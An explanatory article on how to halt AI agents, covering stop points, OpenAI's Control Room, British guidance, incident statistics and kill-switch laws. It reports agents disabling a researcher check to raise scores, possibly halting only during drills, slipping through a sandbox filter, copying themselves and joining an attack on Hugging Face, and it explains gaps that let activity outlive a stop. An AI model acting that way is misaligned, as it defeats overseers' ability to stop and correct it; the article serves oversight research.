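The agent's language model, the tests and the procedure that picks parent versions all stay fixed. The researchers also ran each version in a sandbox with a time limit, which the agent's edits were not meant to reach. A stop in that outer layer applies to every version, as the sealed box on the boat does to every navigation program. In one experiment, some versions improved their scores by disabling a check that the researchers relied on.

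Later systems have changed both how versions are selected and what they may edit. The Huxley–Gödel Machine, from 2025, favours parent versions whose descendants score well, even if the parents' own scores are lower. Hyperagents, a 2026 design from some of the same researchers as the Darwin Gödel Machine, also lets the agent edit the procedure that writes the changes.

If the stop is in the editable part, a version that loses it can still enter the archive, because the tests measure only programming. If losing the stop also improves the score, that version is more likely to become a parent. Researchers could add a stop drill to the tests and reject any version that fails to halt. But after many rounds of selection, some versions might halt only when they detect a drill, so it is safer to keep the stop in the part the agent cannot edit.

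## Stopping activity that runs in many places

Suppose the company that owns the survey boats uses an AI agent to manage the fleet. The agent's program runs on a rented server, sends questions to a language model that another company hosts, and acts on the answers. One afternoon an operator notices the agent routing boats through a naval firing range and kills the program. By then the agent has done four other things:

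- It has sent boat 7 a list of waypoints for the next three hours.
- It has scheduled a script that will send every boat its new route at midnight.
- It has asked a contractor's agent to hire a launch.
- It has started a copy of itself on a second server.

All four carry on. The script needs no language model, and the contractor's agent has its own server and its own model.

A complete stop ends the activity everywhere it runs, including copies, delegated tasks and instructions already sent. Let A(t) be the set of everything running or waiting to run at time t because of the system. A stop ordered at time 0 is complete within time B if A(t) stays empty after B until someone authorised restarts the system.

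The words "at every moment" matter because whatever remains may restart the rest. Suppose the agent and its copy check on each other every ten seconds, and each restarts the other if it has stopped. This is an ordinary way to keep a service available. An operator who kills one and takes fifteen seconds to locate the other will find the first running again. The operator has to kill both before either makes its next check, or first remove something they both need.

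Stopping every part of an activity also gets harder as the activity spreads. If it has twenty parts and a stop command independently reaches each one with probability 0.99, the chance of reaching all twenty is 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82. This assumes the operator has a full list of the parts, but an agent that can start programs and send messages may not have left one.

Even a complete stop does not reverse what a system has already done. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026), a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, points out that sent messages, payments and altered records remain after a halt. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent diverts electricity from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent does not restart the plants, which take days to recover.

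### Where an operator can halt an AI agent

A language model only produces text. If it "sends an email", it has written a request, and an ordinary program with access to the mail account carries it out. An operator can therefore halt an agent by stopping the model, the program or something either one needs. Perez lists six places to do this: the model, the connections to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips and the power supply. The table groups them slightly differently and lists credentials (the passwords and digital keys that let the program use an account) separately.

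| Place | What a halt there ends | How fast | What it can leave running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model service | New decisions by that model | Up to 35 seconds in OpenAI's research systems | Requests already issued, scripts, agents that use another model |
| Agent's program | New actions by that program | Seconds | Copies, scheduled jobs, a restart elsewhere |
| Credentials | Use of the agent's accounts | From at once to hours | Anything that needs no login, orders already accepted |
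| Network | Traffic over the blocked connection | Almost at once | Programs on either side of the block |
| Chips and power | All computing on that hardware | At once if someone cuts the power, days if a licence has to expire | Programs on other hardware |

Revoking credentials varies most in how quickly it stops an agent, because many services issue a temporary pass at login and accept it until it expires. If a pass lasts an hour, an agent that logged in just before noon may keep its access until almost one o'clock, even if the operator changes the password at noon. Blocking a single tool is also unreliable, since the agent may try again or use another tool or route.

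The order of the halts matters too. If the operator begins by disconnecting the rented server from the network, the operator's own commands can no longer reach it. Cutting the power first may corrupt the logs, which could be the only record of where the copy is and what the agent asked the contractor to do. For the fleet agent, a sensible order would be:

1. Stop any boat that is in danger, using its sealed box.
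2. Cancel the agent's credentials and block every connection except the operator's.
3. Cut off the model, then end the program and its copy.
4. Read the logs, delete the midnight script, and tell boat 7 and the contractor to disregard their instructions.

The operator needs separate credentials for the last step, because the agent's no longer work.

These places usually belong to different companies, so one operator can seldom reach them all. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another during a security test exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and some 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Perez, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face could block the agents from its own systems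 but could not shut them down. The agents had communicated through a shared store of software components that they were meant to read but not modify. To halt the group, an operator would have had to close that channel as well, and Perez's list of six does not include it.

### OpenAI's Control Room

On 9 November 2026 OpenAI announced Control Room, a central service that can cut off any job in its research systems from the company's models. A job might be a training run, a test or a batch of data processing. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes how it works:

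1. When a job starts, its code requests an ID from Control Room.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends the ID to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. If someone has ordered a stop, or a monitoring system has, Control Room marks the ID as terminated and the engine refuses the request.

The refusal applies to every engine and every model, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*. OpenAI put the check in the engines because all jobs reach the models through a few shared routes, while researchers write their own job code and change it often. A bug in an experiment therefore can't disable the stop. The stop is logically independent of the code it stops, as in DARPA's helicopter, but here it covers a whole company's research.

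A job can continue producing output for up to 35 seconds after the order to stop it reaches Control Room. Because the engines handle so many requests, they store recent permissions for a short time instead of checking each request. A stored permission works like a very short lease, so a terminated job can keep using it until it expires. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

But the 35 seconds start only when somebody gives the order, and the delay before that can be much longer. In September, an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in its sandbox's internet filter and used it to consult an outside chatbot. Diario TI reports that a monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes and that a person began to review the case three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not. OpenAI said this caused "confusion around whether it should have been stopped", as quoted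 in NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. Someone ended the run by hand two and a half hours later.

In August, OpenAI had already said that teams should pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alarm was false. The rule covered training runs in which OpenAI's stronger models used tools, so it probably applied to this run. Control Room gives the monitor a dependable way to stop an activity, but it doesn't settle who decides whether to stop if the monitor hesitates.

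Control Room also only cuts off the model's output. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the job's own program may keep running, so a script the agent had already written could continue. The article adds that OpenAI has published no independent measurements of the delay and no counts of stopped jobs or false alarms. Control Room covers only research, and OpenAI uses other tools to take down released models.

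If an agent managed to register a second job, terminating the first by its ID would leave the second running. A model started outside the system would never go through its permission check. OpenAI therefore keeps searching for models that bypass Control Room, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*.

Containment limits where an activity can spread, because an agent can't copy itself to a server it can't reach. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models look for a way out. The company also says the Hugging Face attack showed that it should not rely on sandboxes alone.

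### Britain's advice on pulling the plug

Most organisations that use AI agents do not run the models themselves, so they can't build a Control Room. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published advice for them on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which agents had taken unauthorised actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the advice is interim and that formal guidance will replace it.

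The NCSC wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. Turner explains in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that this may take more than ending the agent's process. Organisations should also be able to restrict its network access quickly and break its connection to the model. These are three of the places in the table, and an organisation can usually control them all without help from the model's provider.

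Several of the NCSC's other recommendations also make a complete stop easier, although it presents them mainly as ways to limit damage:

- Each agent should have its own identity. The operator can then cancel one agent's access without locking out the staff or the other agents.
- Credentials should expire as soon as is practical. If the fleet agent's last 15 minutes, a copy that nobody has found loses its access within 15 minutes unless it can renew them.
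- A separate program can add the credentials to the agent's requests, so that the agent never sees them. A copy on another server then has none to use.
- Organisations should make it easy for outsiders to tell whose agent is contacting them. Hugging Face might then have been able to ask OpenAI for a stop on the first day.

The NCSC also suggests running new experiments during office hours, when someone is there to intervene.

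The strictest level of network control allows no outside connection and runs the model on the organisation's own hardware. This prevents most delegation and copying, but it also means the model provider can't stop the agent, so the organisation has to rely on its own shutdown switch.

### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez looked for evidence in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each classified 1,400 incidents independently. Perez settled their disagreements by rules fixed in advance and set aside 187 incidents in which AI was incidental.

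In 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents (80%), nothing stopped the system. Companies withdrew it in 76 cases, government agencies halted it in 58, courts in 41, and platforms or cloud providers in 34. A built-in technical cut-off worked in only 32.

Perez judged that in 340 of the 972 incidents, a stop was available but nobody used it. People also fail to use simpler stops. In February 2026 a man was caught in an escalator at a station near Boston, and riders passed for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped another person in July, someone used the stop within about two minutes.

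In the other 632 incidents, a stop would have been possible, but either nobody had the authority to order it or nobody had built the means to carry it out. Which was missing depended on the kind of harm.

| Kind of incident | Authority missing | Technical means missing |
|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 |
| Harm to society | 129 | 14 |
| Harm from information | 236 | 50 |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 |
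| Autonomous agents, any harm | 5 | 30 |

The last row overlaps with the others. For physical harm and for agents, the technical means were usually missing, which supports the engineering approach that most of this field takes. But the 30 cases in the last row include 15 vehicles and 8 robots, and only 6 software agents. Of the 51 physical cases, 18 involved chatbots, mostly where self-injury or medical advice harmed a user, and a better off switch is an unlikely remedy for those.

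The 80% figure does not measure how often stops fail, because the database lists things that went wrong, and a stop that prevents harm is less likely to be recorded. Perez also did not count withdrawals made after the harm was complete. A Tesla that drove under a lorry in 2016 therefore counts as "no stop", although no order could have arrived in time.

The classification is also uncertain. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of incidents, but on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60%. Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which they agreed and changed 5. The large number of missing legal powers also depends on counting deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap, and some readers would call many of those cases technical. The difference between physical and other harms is large enough to remain despite many classification errors, but Perez had not planned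 that comparison in advance. The study recorded what stopped a system but not whether the stop reached every copy, so it can't show how often stops are complete.

### Who may order a stop

Perez also examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Seven contain a binding requirement to stop something, and only three of those apply to a system while it is running. None provides for halting an agent in several places at once.

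One of the three is the European Union's AI Act, which takes effect in stages. Under Article 14, the provider of a high-risk system must build it so that the person overseeing it can halt it in a safe state using "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The organisation using the system appoints that person, and must suspend the system if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. Public authorities cannot operate the stop control themselves, but national authorities can order a company to withdraw or recall a dangerous system. A recall can include disabling the system, and the company may have up to fifteen working days to comply. The European Commission has a similar power over general-purpose models. The Act doesn't define a safe state, and whether an agent is in one depends on which parts have stopped and what they have left behind.

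Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, divides responsibility more clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and government agencies can also require a suspension.

No American AI law gives a public authority the power to halt a running system. The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would give the Secretary of Homeland Security that power. Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) announced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, though Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

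The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists possible triggers for an order, including a system that sabotages an instruction to shut down, hides its actions from monitors, or causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct. The secretary would act through CISA after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The response has to be proportionate, so an order might begin by limiting access or disabling one ability. The company would carry out the order, preserve the model and its records, and confirm that it had done so. Defying an emergency order could cost the company $20 million a day.

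The bill might not have applied to the attack that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The Hugging Face attack began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released.

An order under the bill would also often be incomplete, because it would go to the model's developer, who can cut off the model but doesn't control the customers' servers. The fleet agent's midnight script would still run, and the agent's program might switch to another company's model. S.B. 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed, defined "full shutdown" more broadly, to include the training run, the model and every modified version the developer controlled, but it didn't cover customers' servers either. California's current law on frontier models, S.B. 53, requires developers to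 report critical safety incidents but gives nobody the power to interrupt a model.

### One central stop or many separate ones

The main argument for a central stop power is that it is faster, because an official can give one order to one company instead of finding every customer and persuading each to act. A single body can also schedule the shutdowns in a safe order and check that each has worked. Korean law, by contrast, lets the head of any central government agency require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people. Perez doubts that a power spread so widely could work in a real emergency.

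Centralising the power doesn't guarantee speed, however. OpenAI owned the model, the servers and the monitor in September, but took two and a half hours to end one run. A government department would be further from the evidence and would have to consult two other departments first. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks the government is very unlikely to be able to use such a law promptly against an intrusion, and more likely to misuse it (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Reason, 2026). He also expects companies to meet the official standard and then stop improving.

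Events in June 2026 lend some support to the worry about misuse. The US Commerce Department used export-control powers to order Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a known way to bypass their safeguards. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including American users, whom the order didn't cover. Full access returned only on 1 July. Anthropic argued that the weakness was narrow and had caused no demonstrated harm. The government published neither the order nor a specific security finding. A law with stated triggers and a proportionality requirement, like H.R. 9917, would at least give a company standards to cite when challenging an order.

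An attacker who can issue orders through a central stop can halt everything it controls, although requiring signatures from several keyholders makes this harder. In some designs, an attacker can cause a halt without forging an order. If a fault or an attacker disables Control Room, for example, the engines refuse every request until it recovers. This design accepts false stops in order to prevent missed ones, which is reasonable for a research laboratory, where a false stop usually just delays some experiments.

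A central stop is harder to justify for services that people rely on. Suppose a thousand hospitals use the same model to help schedule ambulances, and each suffers a false stop lasting one day a year. If the stops are separate, about three hospitals are affected on an average day, and their neighbours can help. If one central stop causes them all, the total is still a thousand lost days, but they fall on the same day and no hospital can get help from a neighbour. H.R. 9917 partly allows for this, because it could require developers to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version of the model. The backup helps only if the same order or attack doesn't stop it too.

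Much of the harm from a central stop comes from how much it shuts down at once. Control Room can end one job and leave thousands running, while Anthropic's only option in June was to withdraw the models from everyone. A regulator who could order a stop for one customer, one ability or one group of agents would have less reason to hesitate, and a mistaken order would do less damage. The developer has to build these narrower controls before an emergency.

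Perez proposes requiring a working stop at each place where someone can halt an agent, together with an emergency public power over the servers and chips it runs on. The separate stops would still work if an attacker disabled the central one, and the public power could reach an agent whose owner was unknown or refused to act. As in any redundant shutdown system, each added stop is another way to trigger a false shutdown. For the survey fleet, the company could let one officer on shore cut off the agent's model and cancel its credentials, but leave each boat's motor controlled by its own sealed box. A false order to stop the agent would then delay the next day's routes without leaving ten thousand boats adrift.
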